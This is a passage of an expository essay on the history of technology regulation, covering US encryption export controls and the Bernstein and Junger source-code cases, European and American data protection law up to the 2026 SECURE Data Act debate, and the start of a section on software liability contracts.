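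The same year, AT&T announced an encrypted telephone for ordinary buyers. The government feared that such phones would defeat lawful wiretaps, and on April 16, 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip in response. The chip would encrypt phone calls strongly, with an 80-bit key, but the government would keep a copy of the key, an arrangement called key escrow. Two agencies would each hold half of the copy so that neither could listen alone, and officials with legal authority could combine the halves.

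Almost every written comment that the government received opposed the plan, but it adopted the standard in February 1994 for voluntary use. AT&T built the chip into its phone, but hardly anyone else wanted it. Industry objected especially to government agencies holding the keys, and foreign customers had reason to avoid a product that the American government could unlock. The administration then proposed that private companies hold the keys instead, and renamed the scheme key recovery. The government was better organised than any other interest involved, but after years of trying it still could not get people to accept the rule it wanted.

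The government also struggled to control software that was given away. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and by 1991 it was spreading over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated him for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code, the version that programmers write and read, as a book in a typeface that was easy to scan back into a computer file. The government did not try to stop it. In 1998 a Swiss company legally built its own version from a printed book, and a Dutch firm sold it under the PGP name.

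In May 1996 the National Research Council published its study. Thirteen of the panel's sixteen members had security clearances, and so many were former officials that opponents of the controls expected the panel to side with the government. Instead, it concluded that wider use of cryptography would on balance do more good than harm. It called key escrow unproven and advised the government to experiment with it rather than promote it. It also wanted 56-bit products to be easy to export, but it recommended relaxing export controls gradually, not ending them.

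On November 15, 1996, President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. The department's rules, issued on December 30, let companies export products of any strength if they included key recovery. Companies that promised to develop key recovery could export 56-bit products without it for two years, but they had to renew the licence every six months so that officials could check their progress.

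This was the first regulation with a separate category for civilian encryption, twenty years after Diffie and Hellman's paper. Exporters had two reasons to doubt that it was a real change. The staff who had handled licences at the State Department moved to Commerce with the work, and Commerce, which normally considered whether a product was already available abroad, would not do so for encryption under the new rules. The order also stated that the government controlled encryption software because of its "functional capacity", not its value as information. This seems to respond to Bernstein's case, in which a judge had already ruled that source code was speech.

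### Bernstein, Karn and Junger

Bernstein's program, Snuffle, was partly a joke about the rules. The government restricted encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short string from which nobody can work out the original. Snuffle showed how to build encryption out of any good hash function, which made the distinction look absurd. The source code took up fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function itself, so Snuffle could not encrypt anything on its own.

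In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition, and at first said that the academic paper about it needed a licence too. Bernstein sued on February 21, 1995. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* gives the dates that follow. On April 15, 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel became the first judge to rule that source code was speech. On December 9 she found that the munitions rules were a prior restraint. After the controls moved to the Commerce Department, Bernstein had to challenge the new rules as well, and Patel ruled against those on August 25, 1997. Two weeks later she suspended her order while the government appealed.

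On May 6, 1999, three appeals judges upheld her decision by two votes to one, in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher's argument for the majority had three steps:

1. **Source code expresses ideas.** A computer cannot run it until another program has translated it into machine instructions, called object code. Cryptographers write it for each other, much as mathematicians write equations.
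2. **Officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason.** The only test was whether an export fitted American security and foreign policy interests.
3. **There were no real safeguards.** Officials had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and an applicant could not take a refusal to court.

The government answered that source code differed from a recipe or a blueprint because it could make a computer do something. Fletcher replied that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this could not give officials the power to license speech. But she described the holding as narrow. She wrote that much software was not expressive, and the court took no position on object code, the form in which companies normally sold software.

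Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics like Bernstein used source code to explain ideas, but thought most people wanted it to encrypt things, which made it more like a tool than a text. On this view, Bernstein might have won an exemption for Snuffle but could not overturn the whole licensing system. The argument has some force, and people now disagree about a similar one for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

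In FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), a lawyer called it "a huge 'if'" whether the ruling would remain the law. The government asked for a rehearing, and on September 30, 1999, the court agreed to hear the case again before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, which left it with no binding force. The larger panel never heard the case, because the government changed the rules in January 2000 and the judges sent the case back to Patel in April. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. In July 2003 Patel ruled that Bernstein lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue, and the case ended with a win for the government.

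Two other challengers lost in the trial courts. Karn, who wanted to export the disk, lost in March 1996. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on a course website, lost in July 1998. The judge in his case thought source code was "inherently functional".

Junger won on appeal. In *Junger v. Daley*, three Sixth Circuit judges held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code. They compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They added that the government could still regulate code for what it does if it showed that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. They did not decide whether the export rules passed that test. Unlike the Bernstein opinion, this one stayed in force, and it binds federal trial courts in four states. But the judges issued it on April 4, 2000, almost three months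 after the government had relaxed the rules.

### Congress and the White House, 1996 to 2000

In 1996 members of Congress began introducing bills to loosen the controls. The House considered the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act in 1997, but two committees, National Security and Intelligence, rewrote it to keep or tighten the controls. In September 1997 Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, went further and asked the Senate to require key recovery in every encryption product made in or imported into the United States. Vice President Al Gore said this was the FBI's view and not a change of policy.

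In September 1998 the administration began to retreat, announcing that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. By then customers expected 128 bits.

A new version of the SAFE bill followed in February 1999. It gained more than 250 co-sponsors, including most of the leaders of both parties, in a House of 435 members. Five committees approved it, each in a different version. Three versions would have loosened export controls, while those from the Armed Services and Intelligence committees would have given the president more power to restrict exports. On July 23 all five versions went to the Rules Committee, which decides what reaches the House floor, and the bill got no further.

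On September 16, 1999, Gore announced that the government would stop using key length to decide what companies could export. The Commerce Department issued the rule on January 14, 2000, about 23 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper. After a single technical review, a company could export retail encryption products with keys of any length to all but seven countries. People could publish source code openly online without a licence, as long as they told the department. In February the department reportedly wrote to Bernstein that he could put his program on his website.

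### What made the government give way

The courts did not end the controls. They probably helped to win the exemption for published source code, which mattered a lot to researchers. But companies became free to export strong encryption products mainly because of industry pressure and the prospect that Congress would respond to it. The order of events is the first reason to think so.

| Date | What changed for exporters | Where the lawsuits stood |
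|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Quick approval for keys up to 40 bits | Nobody had sued |
| December 1996 | 56 bits, with a promise of key recovery | Bernstein had won in the trial court; Karn had lost |
| September 1998 | 56 bits, without the promise | The government had appealed against Bernstein; Junger had lost |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length | The appeals court had withdrawn its Bernstein ruling |
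| July 2000 | Immediate exports to 23 friendly countries, including their governments | Bernstein and Junger were both back in trial courts |

The executive branch made all of these changes. The first came before any lawsuit, and the 1998 change came when the government had won about as often as it had lost. No ruling against the controls was in force in January 2000. The reasoning in the Bernstein ruling covered source code written by scientists, so even if the ruling had survived, a company that sold finished software could not have relied on it with much confidence.

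The argument that the courts ended the controls is stronger for source code. The 1999 draft of the new rule had no exemption for freely published code. Industry and privacy groups objected, and the department added one while the Bernstein case was awaiting rehearing. Diffie and Landau think the government was glad to have the case sent back, because it feared the Supreme Court would otherwise strike down the controls on source code. If they are right, the threat of losing in court gave the government a reason to relax the controls on its own terms before a judge could impose worse ones.

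Industry had the clearest influence on who got relief and when. The government loosened the rules for banks in 1997 and for insurers, health companies and online merchants in 1998. Individuals came last. In March 1998 more than a hundred companies and organisations, including Microsoft, America Online and the National Rifle Association, formed a lobby called Americans for Computer Privacy. The final rule satisfied the computer industry, but the American Civil Liberties Union and other privacy groups still found it too cumbersome for individuals. Diffie and Landau add that Gore was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley. That is an opponent's reading of his motives, but he did make the announcement personally.

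The companies' best argument was foreign competition. A 1997 survey found 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted more than 800 from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, forecast that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002, a range so wide that the forecast was at best a rough guess. Officials replied that few people used the foreign products and that some were weaker than advertised.

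Foreign supply cannot be the whole explanation, because PGP was available abroad for most of the 1990s and the controls stayed in place. But foreign supply had a visible effect in 2000. In June the European Union ended its own controls on exports among its members and to close partners, and on July 17 the United States matched the change for the same countries.

The SAFE bill's influence is harder to judge. Diffie and Landau write that the bill was heading for a vote when the administration gave in, and that the White House changed the rules itself to avoid losing control of them to Congress. But the Congressional Research Service describes five partly contradictory versions of the bill in the Rules Committee. The administration had also promised to veto earlier bills, and overriding a veto would have taken 290 votes in the House if every member voted. So Congress was probably not about to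 force the administration to change the rules. Still, a bill backed by a majority of the House made the old policy look temporary, and Gore's announcement came eight weeks after the five committees had finished.

Two other changes weakened support for the controls inside the government. Officials had publicly defended the controls by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, so their proposals came to suit the police more than the intelligence agencies. The agencies then lost some of their enthusiasm. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and they needed it to be secure.

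No disaster led the government to relax the rules, but the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 tested whether it would restore them. A few weeks later, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea. There was no evidence that encryption had contributed to the failure to prevent the attacks, and by then the industry, the military and much of the government had an interest in keeping it available.

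### What stayed under control

The January 2000 rule left a licensing system in place, with large exceptions:

- **Seven countries.** Exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria stayed off limits.
- **Foreign governments.** Products that did not count as retail still needed a licence if the buyer was a government, until the July 2000 change removed this for 23 countries.
- **Network equipment.** The definition of retail left out products meant to protect large communications networks, which are the main targets of American eavesdropping.
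- **Review and reporting.** Companies had to submit products for review before export, and report many sales of products with keys longer than 64 bits.
- **Publication.** Posting encryption code online still counted as an export, and people who published source code had to notify the government.

Diffie and Landau thought that the duty to notify might itself be an unconstitutional restraint on publication. Privacy groups wanted Congress to put the new policy into a statute, because a later administration could reverse a rule that a department had made alone.

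The rule also left open whether governments may demand a way into encrypted data. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 made American telephone companies build equipment that the police could tap. The law requires a company to decrypt messages that the company encrypted, but not messages that its customers encrypted. Key recovery would have let the police read the customers' messages too, but a group of cryptographers and computer scientists warned in the 1990s that it would also create "a new and vulnerable path" for thieves and spies.

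The argument has continued into the 2020s. In late 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies, US officials advised people at particular risk to use encrypted messaging. British officials, by contrast, secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and in February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but newspapers reported in October that it had issued a new order limited to British users. In June 2025 the European Commission published plans to give police lawful access to data, with a technical roadmap on encryption to follow in 2026. Congress had still not required American companies to build in a way for the police to read their customers' encrypted messages.

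## Does a law need a crisis first? Data protection since the 1960s

The American government relaxed its controls on cryptography without a disaster, but relaxing a rule may be easier than making one. Data protection is a better test of whether a new rule needs a crisis. Data protection law regulates how organisations collect, store, use and share information about people. Americans and Europeans began asking for it in the 1960s because computers had made it cheap to combine the files that government offices and companies kept on people. Those files had long been on paper in separate buildings, so combining them had been slow and expensive.

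European countries did not need a crisis to pass general data protection laws. The first ones came before anything had gone badly wrong, and one regulation now covers almost every organisation that handles personal data in the European Union. The United States instead passed laws for particular kinds of records. It has had several large privacy scandals since the 1970s, but none has led to a general federal law as of December 2026.

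### Europe's first laws

The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law on October 7, 1970. The year before, it had set up a central computing office and regional centres to process state and local authorities' records. The City of Wiesbaden's online encyclopedia entry *Hessian Data Protection Officer (HDSB)* describes the act as a response to "the increasing automation of data processing". German lawyers had been writing about automated administration since the early 1960s, so the American privacy debate was only one influence.

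The act covered only public authorities in Hesse. People could have wrong information about themselves corrected, and the state parliament elected an independent commissioner to supervise the authorities. The commissioner also had to watch whether computers gave the executive an advantage over parliament and the local councils, so the legislators were protecting their own position as well as the public's privacy.

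Sweden passed the first national data protection law, the Data Act, on May 11, 1973. Swedes have had a right to see most official documents since the eighteenth century. This caused little trouble when a visitor had to ask for one paper at a time, but once agencies kept records on magnetic tape, a company could ask for details of the whole population. The 1970 census made many people aware of the problem, and a government commission already studying official secrecy took it up. The Data Act generally required an organisation to get a permit from a new Data Inspection Board before keeping a computer file on people. Unlike Hesse's law, it also covered companies.

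The French case comes closer to the crisis view. In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a government plan, known as SAFARI, to link official files through a single number for each person. The government stopped the project and appointed a commission, whose work led to a general data protection law on January 6, 1978. The scandal was real, but it was about a plan, and nobody had yet used the linked files against anyone.

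West Germany passed a federal data protection law covering government and business around the start of 1977. The historian Frohman describes the country as a pioneer both in using computers to monitor its population and in protecting privacy. The two were probably connected, because ambitious government databases gave people something specific to regulate.

Germany's Nazi past gives some support to the view that data protection laws needed a crisis first. The Nazi state had used census and other official records against its victims, and *Privacy Law and History* (2013), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that memories of this were still strong when West Germany planned a census in the early 1980s. Those memories surely mattered, but the Nazi state had fallen 25 years before Hesse acted, and Germany's past cannot explain why Sweden passed the first national law.

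The same census led to Europe's most important early court ruling on personal data. The government planned to ask more than 150 questions and use the answers both for statistics and to update local registers of residents. Many people protested, and some challenged the census in the Federal Constitutional Court. In December 1983 the court held that people have a constitutional right to decide, in principle, who may learn and use information about them, which Germans call informational self-determination. According to BvD (2023), the German association of data protection officers, the idea came from a 1971 expert report, and the court derived the right from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free personal development. The ruling came thirteen years after Hesse's act, so it strengthened law that legislators had already made.

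By 1981 Norway, Denmark, Austria and Luxembourg also had data protection laws, and these differed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from what is now the European Union, responded with a treaty, Convention 108, which opened for signature on January 28, 1981. Countries that joined had to write basic data protection principles into their own law. In return, other members could not block the flow of personal data to them merely to protect privacy. Even Britain, whose government had little enthusiasm for the subject, passed a Data Protection Act in 1984, largely so that it could join. Ministers feared that British firms would otherwise lose business that depended on foreign data.

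### The single market and the 1995 Directive

Trade was an even clearer motive for the next step. In 1989 Fiat's French branch wanted to send staff records to its head office in Italy, which had no data protection law. The French data protection authority allowed the transfer only after Fiat signed a contract promising to handle the records by French standards. A European company could not easily run a single personnel system if each country's regulator might block the transfer of data abroad.

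In 1990, when five of the European Community's twelve members still had no general data protection law, the European Commission proposed a common one. The Data Protection Directive followed on October 24, 1995. A directive is a European law that sets goals member states must meet through their national laws. This one required them to protect personal data in the public and private sectors, to set up independent supervisors, and to stop blocking data flows to other member states on privacy grounds. They had three years to comply, but several were late.

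Countries with strong laws had little reason to fear the directive, because its preamble stated that harmonisation must not reduce the protection people already had. Data protection commissioners also supported a common law. The early national laws had created their jobs and given them the power to hold up data transfers, so by 1990 an organised group inside government wanted more regulation.

The directive also restricted transfers to countries outside Europe that lacked adequate protection, which was a problem for the United States. In 2000 the two sides agreed on Safe Harbor, a scheme in which American companies could volunteer to follow European principles and the American government would enforce their promises. The European Court of Justice struck it down in 2015 and its successor in 2020. European law changed how American companies handled Europeans' data, but Americans gained no general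 right to the same treatment.

### The GDPR and the Snowden disclosures

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive and, as a regulation, applies directly in every member state without a national law to carry it out. The Commission proposed it in January 2012, arguing that national versions of the directive had diverged and that the old rules predated social networks and cloud computing. No scandal prompted the proposal. Companies and foreign governments lobbied hard against parts of it, members of the European Parliament proposed almost 4,000 amendments, and the committee vote was postponed repeatedly.

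In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing that the agency collected data from large American internet companies. Supporters of the GDPR used the resulting outrage to advance it. The parliamentary committee approved its version that October, and the full Parliament followed in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10. The disclosures also affected the text. An early draft had included a clause restricting foreign authorities' access to Europeans' data, but the Commission had dropped it. Parliament put the clause back, and the final law contains a weaker version.

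The EU's national governments, which had to agree to the GDPR, did not settle their position until June 2015, two years after Snowden's disclosures. The EU adopted the law on April 27, 2016, and it took effect on May 25, 2018. It does not regulate the surveillance Snowden exposed, because national security is outside its scope. The disclosures did not start the law, but they probably made it stronger and may have kept it from failing in committee. Nobody can tell how many months they saved.

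The GDPR covers nearly any use of personal data, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its rules apply whatever technology is used, so regulators could later apply them to ChatGPT without a new law.

### The United States cancels a database

In 1965 a committee of American social scientists proposed a federal data centre, later known as the National Data Center. Agencies held huge collections of tapes and punched cards that economists could not easily use together, and the centre would have gathered them in one place for statistical research.

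In July 1966 a House subcommittee led by Representative Cornelius Gallagher held hearings on the plan. Its supporters insisted that they wanted only statistics, not information about individuals. Critics answered that researchers could not link a person's tax, census and social security records without identifying the person in some way, and that a later government could use the result as a file on everybody. The supporters had no convincing way to prevent this, and by 1968 the plan had been dropped.

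Hesse and the United States faced the same problem at nearly the same time. Hesse built its computer centres and passed a law to govern them. The United States cancelled the centre and passed no such law, while federal agencies went on computerising their files separately. Cancelling the most visible project may even have made a general law less likely, because it removed what people feared.

Congress did act on one kind of private file. Credit bureaus collected reports on people's debts, habits and reputations and sold them to lenders, insurers and employers, usually without letting the people concerned see them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act became law on October 26, 1970, nineteen days after Hesse's act. It gave people a right to know what was in their files and to dispute errors, made bureaus drop most old information, and let people sue. It also shielded the bureaus from most defamation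 claims. For a short time, Hesse regulated government files but not private ones, while the United States did the reverse.

### Fair information practices and the Privacy Act

In 1972 the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) asked an advisory committee, chaired by the computer scientist Willis Ware, to study automated files on people and the spreading use of social security numbers. Its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), set out five principles that it called fair information practices:

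1. **No secret systems.** No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret. The other rules depend on this one, because people cannot ask about a file they have never heard of.
2. **Access.** People must have a way to find out what is in their record and how the organisation uses it.
3. **Limits on new uses.** People must be able to prevent information collected for one purpose from serving another without their consent. A hospital, for instance, could not pass a patient's address to an insurance salesman.
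4. **Correction.** People must have a way to correct or amend their records.
5. **Reliability and security.** Any organisation that keeps or uses personal records must make sure they are reliable enough for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

The committee wanted Congress to make these practices binding on all automated personal data systems, public and private, and to let people sue over violations. It rejected a new agency to regulate the whole field. Europe later applied versions of the principles much more widely, through Convention 108, the directive and the GDPR.

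Watergate gave Congress a reason to act on the report. President Nixon's aides had tried to use tax records against political opponents, and in May 1974 Senator Sam Ervin, who had led the Senate's Watergate investigation, introduced a bill on personal files. His first version covered state governments and private companies as well as federal agencies, and it would have created a federal privacy board. Businesses objected to being covered, and President Ford, who succeeded Nixon in August, objected to the board. Ford signed the Privacy Act on December 31, 1974. It applied only to federal agencies, and instead of a board it set up a temporary commission to study the state governments and companies it left out.

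Watergate probably explains why Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, and it may also explain why the law was much narrower than the HEW committee had recommended. Because the scandal was about government, it was easier to justify regulating government than to explain why a bank or a department store should face the same rules.

Even within government, the act weakened the third principle. An agency can share records without consent for a "routine use", one compatible with the purpose for which they were collected, if it has published a notice describing that use. The handling of federal files is still disputed. On December 3, 2026, Representative April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, introduced a Federal Data Stewardship Act to let Americans hold the administration accountable for how it treats their personal data, according to her office's *Representative April McClain Delaney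 Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026).

### General powers and sector laws

American companies outside the credit business faced no equivalent of the Privacy Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, filled part of the gap by using its general power to stop "unfair or deceptive" practices. In 1998 it brought its first internet privacy case, against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages. GeoCities had told users that it would not share certain information without their permission, and the FTC alleged that it had shared the information anyway.

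Roughly as the general-law view predicts, the FTC applied an old rule against deceiving customers to a new industry without a new statute. The method has a serious weakness, because a company can avoid breaking promises by making few of them. Its safest course is a long, vague privacy policy that permits almost everything. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, and must obtain an order and then show that the company violated it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 because it had broken an order from 2012.

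The FTC itself decided this was not enough. In 2000, after the industry had promised for several years to regulate itself, the agency surveyed websites that collected personal information. Only 20 percent of a random sample and 42 percent of the most popular sites at least partly followed each of four fair information practices. The commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. A new chairman withdrew the request in 2001 and promised to enforce existing law more vigorously. The survey is fairly strong evidence that private rules do not fill gaps on their own, since most companies did not comply even though they knew a statute was possible.

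Congress preferred to regulate one kind of record at a time, with laws on school records in 1974, video rentals in 1988, health insurance and medical data in 1996, young children's data online in 1998 and financial data in 1999. As a result, protection depends on who holds the information. Federal privacy rules apply to a diagnosis in a doctor's files but generally not to the same diagnosis typed into a search engine. Later general privacy laws have left these federal rules in place. Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, notes that every state consumer privacy law exempts data that the federal sector laws cover.

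### California's act of 2018

California passed the first general American data protection law for private companies 48 years after the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, became interested in the subject after a Google engineer told him that people would be alarmed to learn how much the company knew about them. Californians can put a proposed law directly to the voters if enough of them sign a petition. Mactaggart spent about $3 million on a privacy initiative, and the campaign submitted about 629,000 signatures, when it needed 366,000.

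In March 2018, while the campaign was collecting signatures, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook soon stopped funding the opposition to the initiative. The scandal helped the campaign, but Mactaggart had already filed the initiative the previous autumn.

Technology companies feared the initiative more than a statute, partly because the legislature would have found it very hard to amend once voters had passed it. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw it if legislators passed an acceptable law by June 28, the deadline for withdrawing it. They wrote the California Consumer Privacy Act in about a week and passed it unanimously, and the governor signed it the same day. The act gave people the right to see their data, delete it and stop companies from selling it. As a concession to companies,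 it let people sue only over certain data breaches, while the initiative would have let them sue more widely.

The case fits poorly with the organised-interest view, because the largest companies in the field opposed the rule and a wealthy outsider with no business stake in it won. But he could win because the ballot let him bypass the legislature, and industry still shaped the final text. Industry then had more success in other states. Virginia passed the second general state law in 2021, and Reuters reported that an Amazon lobbyist had supplied the original draft. Most later states followed something like Virginia's model.

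Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, describes the framework now common among state privacy laws. People can see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. In most states only the attorney general can enforce the law. California's law is the only one that also protects employees and people acting for a business.

Four states passed privacy laws in 2026, after none did in 2025. According to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026), the laws take effect on January 1, 2027 in Louisiana and Oklahoma, May 1, 2027 in Alabama, and January 1, 2028 in Vermont. Vermont will also require companies to state whether they use personal information to train large language models.

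This brings the total to 23 or 24 states, depending on whether one counts Florida. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, a technology trade association's press release, gives 23, while Byte Back gives 24. Florida's main privacy act applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that also run certain kinds of business, such as a large app store. The 19 other laws already in force cover a little over two-fifths of the American population. New York, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Ohio have no general consumer privacy law. The Massachusetts House passed a bill by 146 votes to 0 in June (WBUR, *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill*, 2026), but the state still had no law in October. That month, Suresh (2026) argued in *To maximize consumer protection, new data privacy law must include* that only a right for individuals to sue would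 properly protect people.

### What the scandals produced

Hesse, Sweden, Convention 108 and the 1995 Directive are all evidence against the claim that binding rules usually need a crisis first. There is more support for the claim that rules soon follow a crisis, at least for narrow laws, as the American record shows.

| Event | Main federal response |
|---|---|
| Watergate, 1972–74 | Privacy Act for federal agencies, 1974 |
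| A newspaper prints the video rentals of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, 1987 | Video Privacy Protection Act, 1988 |
| Snowden disclosures, 2013 | A law ending the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, 2015 |
| Theft of data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, 2017 | Free credit freezes, 2018 |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | $5 billion penalty for Facebook, 2019 |

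The government responded to each scandal with measures about as broad as the scandal itself. People were angry at a particular agency or company, and Congress could satisfy them by dealing with it. A general law imposes costs on every business that keeps records, including thousands that had nothing to do with the scandal and will lobby against it. This may be why the small harm to Judge Bork produced a statute within about a year, while the much larger Equifax breach did not produce a general one. Breaches led the states to pass notification laws, but those require a company to report a loss of data and put few limits on what it may collect.

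The Snowden disclosures come closest to a controlled comparison, because the same documents became public in Europe and the United States at the same time. The European Parliament was already considering a draft general data protection law, and the disclosures helped it pass. Congress had no such bill close to passage and changed only the surveillance rules. A scandal seems to help most when a law has already been drafted and is on the agenda.

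The European laws are not independent evidence, because countries copied their neighbours and later had to match European requirements. They could be counted as a single success that spread. But a crisis does not explain the first laws, in Hesse and Sweden.

### How preemption keeps the gap open

Federal preemption takes two main forms. A "floor" sets a minimum that states can add to, while a "ceiling" prevents them from going further. Suppose California gives companies 45 days to delete a person's data on request, and a new federal law gives them 90. If the federal law is a floor, the 45-day limit still applies in California. If it is a ceiling, Californians may have to wait 90 days. Either way, people in states with no such law gain a right to deletion.

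State privacy laws created both the main demand for a federal law and much of the resistance to it. Before California passed its law in 2018, no state had a general consumer privacy law, so a federal ceiling would have taken very little away from people, and companies had little reason to want a federal law. Companies now have to follow many similar but not identical state laws, and a federal statute would help them most if it replaced all of these. People who already have strong rights under state laws, and the legislators who represent them, have an interest in keeping those laws. California alone elects 52 of the 435 members of the House.

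Two bills tried to settle this with a compromise. The first, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, would have preempted most state privacy laws while giving Americans stronger national rights, including a limited right to sue. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 in July. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, then objected that it did not guarantee the same protections as her state's law, and it never reached a vote of the full House. Senator Maria Cantwell, whose committee controlled the bill's path in the Senate, also thought it too weak.

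In 2024 Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, proposed a similar trade in the American Privacy Rights Act. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, describes the bill's preemption as very broad. House Republican leaders disliked the bill, civil rights groups turned against it after its sponsors removed protections against discrimination, and the committee cancelled its vote that June. Preemption was not the only obstacle. Democrats have generally wanted people to be able to sue, and businesses have resisted that about as firmly as Californians have resisted a federal limit on state protections.

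The bill now before Congress, the SECURE Data Act, would preempt state laws without allowing private lawsuits in return. Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced it on April 21, 2026. It would give people rights much like those in most state laws and leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*, expect it to displace state consumer privacy laws and registers of data brokers (companies that trade in personal information), because it would preempt any state law that "relates to" its provisions.

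At a June hearing on the SECURE Data Act, described in Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), Representative Gus Bilirakis complained that Americans' protection "depends entirely on which state they're in". The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *The SECURE Data Act* presents the bill as the advertising industry's best legislative opportunity in years and lists its preemption of state laws among its attractions.

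Fitzgerald (2026), testifying in opposition for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told the committee that the bill sets "a weaker standard than the weakest state law" and makes it the national ceiling. Fitzgerald's best example is data minimisation, the rule that companies should collect only what they need. The bill would limit them to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes they have disclosed, so a company could collect more by disclosing more. The FTC's cases against broken promises have the same weakness, and the bill's rule falls well short of the HEW committee's third principle. California's privacy agency also opposes the bill. It warned in April that more than 100 million Americans would lose protections, according to Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky, Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026).

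At the end of August the bill was still in committee with eleven sponsors, all Republicans, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026). Cobun Zweifel-Keegan told Quinlan in September that the chance of a comprehensive law passing before the end of the year was "vanishingly small". The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the term ends on January 3, 2027. Meanwhile, Congress has begun a similar argument about preempting state AI laws.

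European legislators faced the same problem. The GDPR largely replaced national data protection laws, much as a federal statute would replace state ones. Its rules were close to the level of the stronger national laws, so Germany and France gave up little. Companies in countries with weak laws also stood to gain, because regulators elsewhere could block data transfers to them. American states have no comparable power over one another. Each state's law covers its residents' data even when the data is held in other states, which raises companies' costs but does not push other states to pass strong laws. American companies therefore gain from any single national law, even a weak one. Europe's data protection commissioners asked for a common law in 1990, and in 2026 the California agency, their closest American counterpart, is asking Congress not to pass one.

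## Can contracts and standards take the place of law? Software liability since 1969

In the 1990s, American websites promised to protect privacy without a statute, and most did not. Software liability is a much longer test of private rules. It is the question of who pays when a program fails and someone loses money, property or health. American companies have mostly answered that question in their contracts since 1969, when IBM began to sell software separately from its computers.

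These contracts did fill the gap, in that everyone knows roughly who bears the loss, usually the buyer. Technical standards have protected people better, but only where a regulator or a card network could bar companies that ignored the standards from the market. The United States still has no general statute on software liability. In the European Union, a new law that treats software as a product applies from December 9, 2026, but it protects individuals, not businesses.

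### Software gets its own price

IBM used to give programs away because they helped it sell computers. Independent firms offered software products by the mid-1960s, but IBM's free programs undercut them. The Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product* traces a federal antitrust suit against IBM to complaints from its rivals. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) dates IBM's decision to charge separately for software to December 1968, when the company hoped to head off the suit. The Justice Department sued in January 1969 anyway, and IBM announced its new prices that June. Grad (2002), a former IBM manager, notes that many people regard this change as the pivotal event in the growth of the business software market.

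It is reasonable to count the gap from 1969, because there was almost no market for application software that year. Counting from the first independent products would add about four years. Once a program had its own price, it needed its own contract, and lawyers had to decide what kind of thing the customer was buying.

### Why an American buyer recovers little

When a business loses money because a program it bought fails, its lawyer will probably start with sales law. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute whose rules on sales of goods apply in every state except Louisiana, holds sellers to an implied warranty, an unstated promise that the goods are fit for ordinary use. It was unclear at first whether software counted as goods, since a program can be a disk in a box or months of a consultant's work. By the 1990s most courts treated packaged software as goods. In *Advent Systems v.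 Unisys* (1991), for example, a federal appeals court compared a program on a disk to music on a compact disc.

So far this is what the general-law view predicts, because judges extended an old statute to a new product. But the code also lets a seller disclaim the implied warranty, usually with a conspicuous notice, and limit what the buyer can recover. Software licences commonly disclaim the warranty, cap the seller's liability at the price paid, and exclude "consequential damages", such as lost profits. Courts can strike out grossly unfair limits, but they rarely do so in disputes between businesses.

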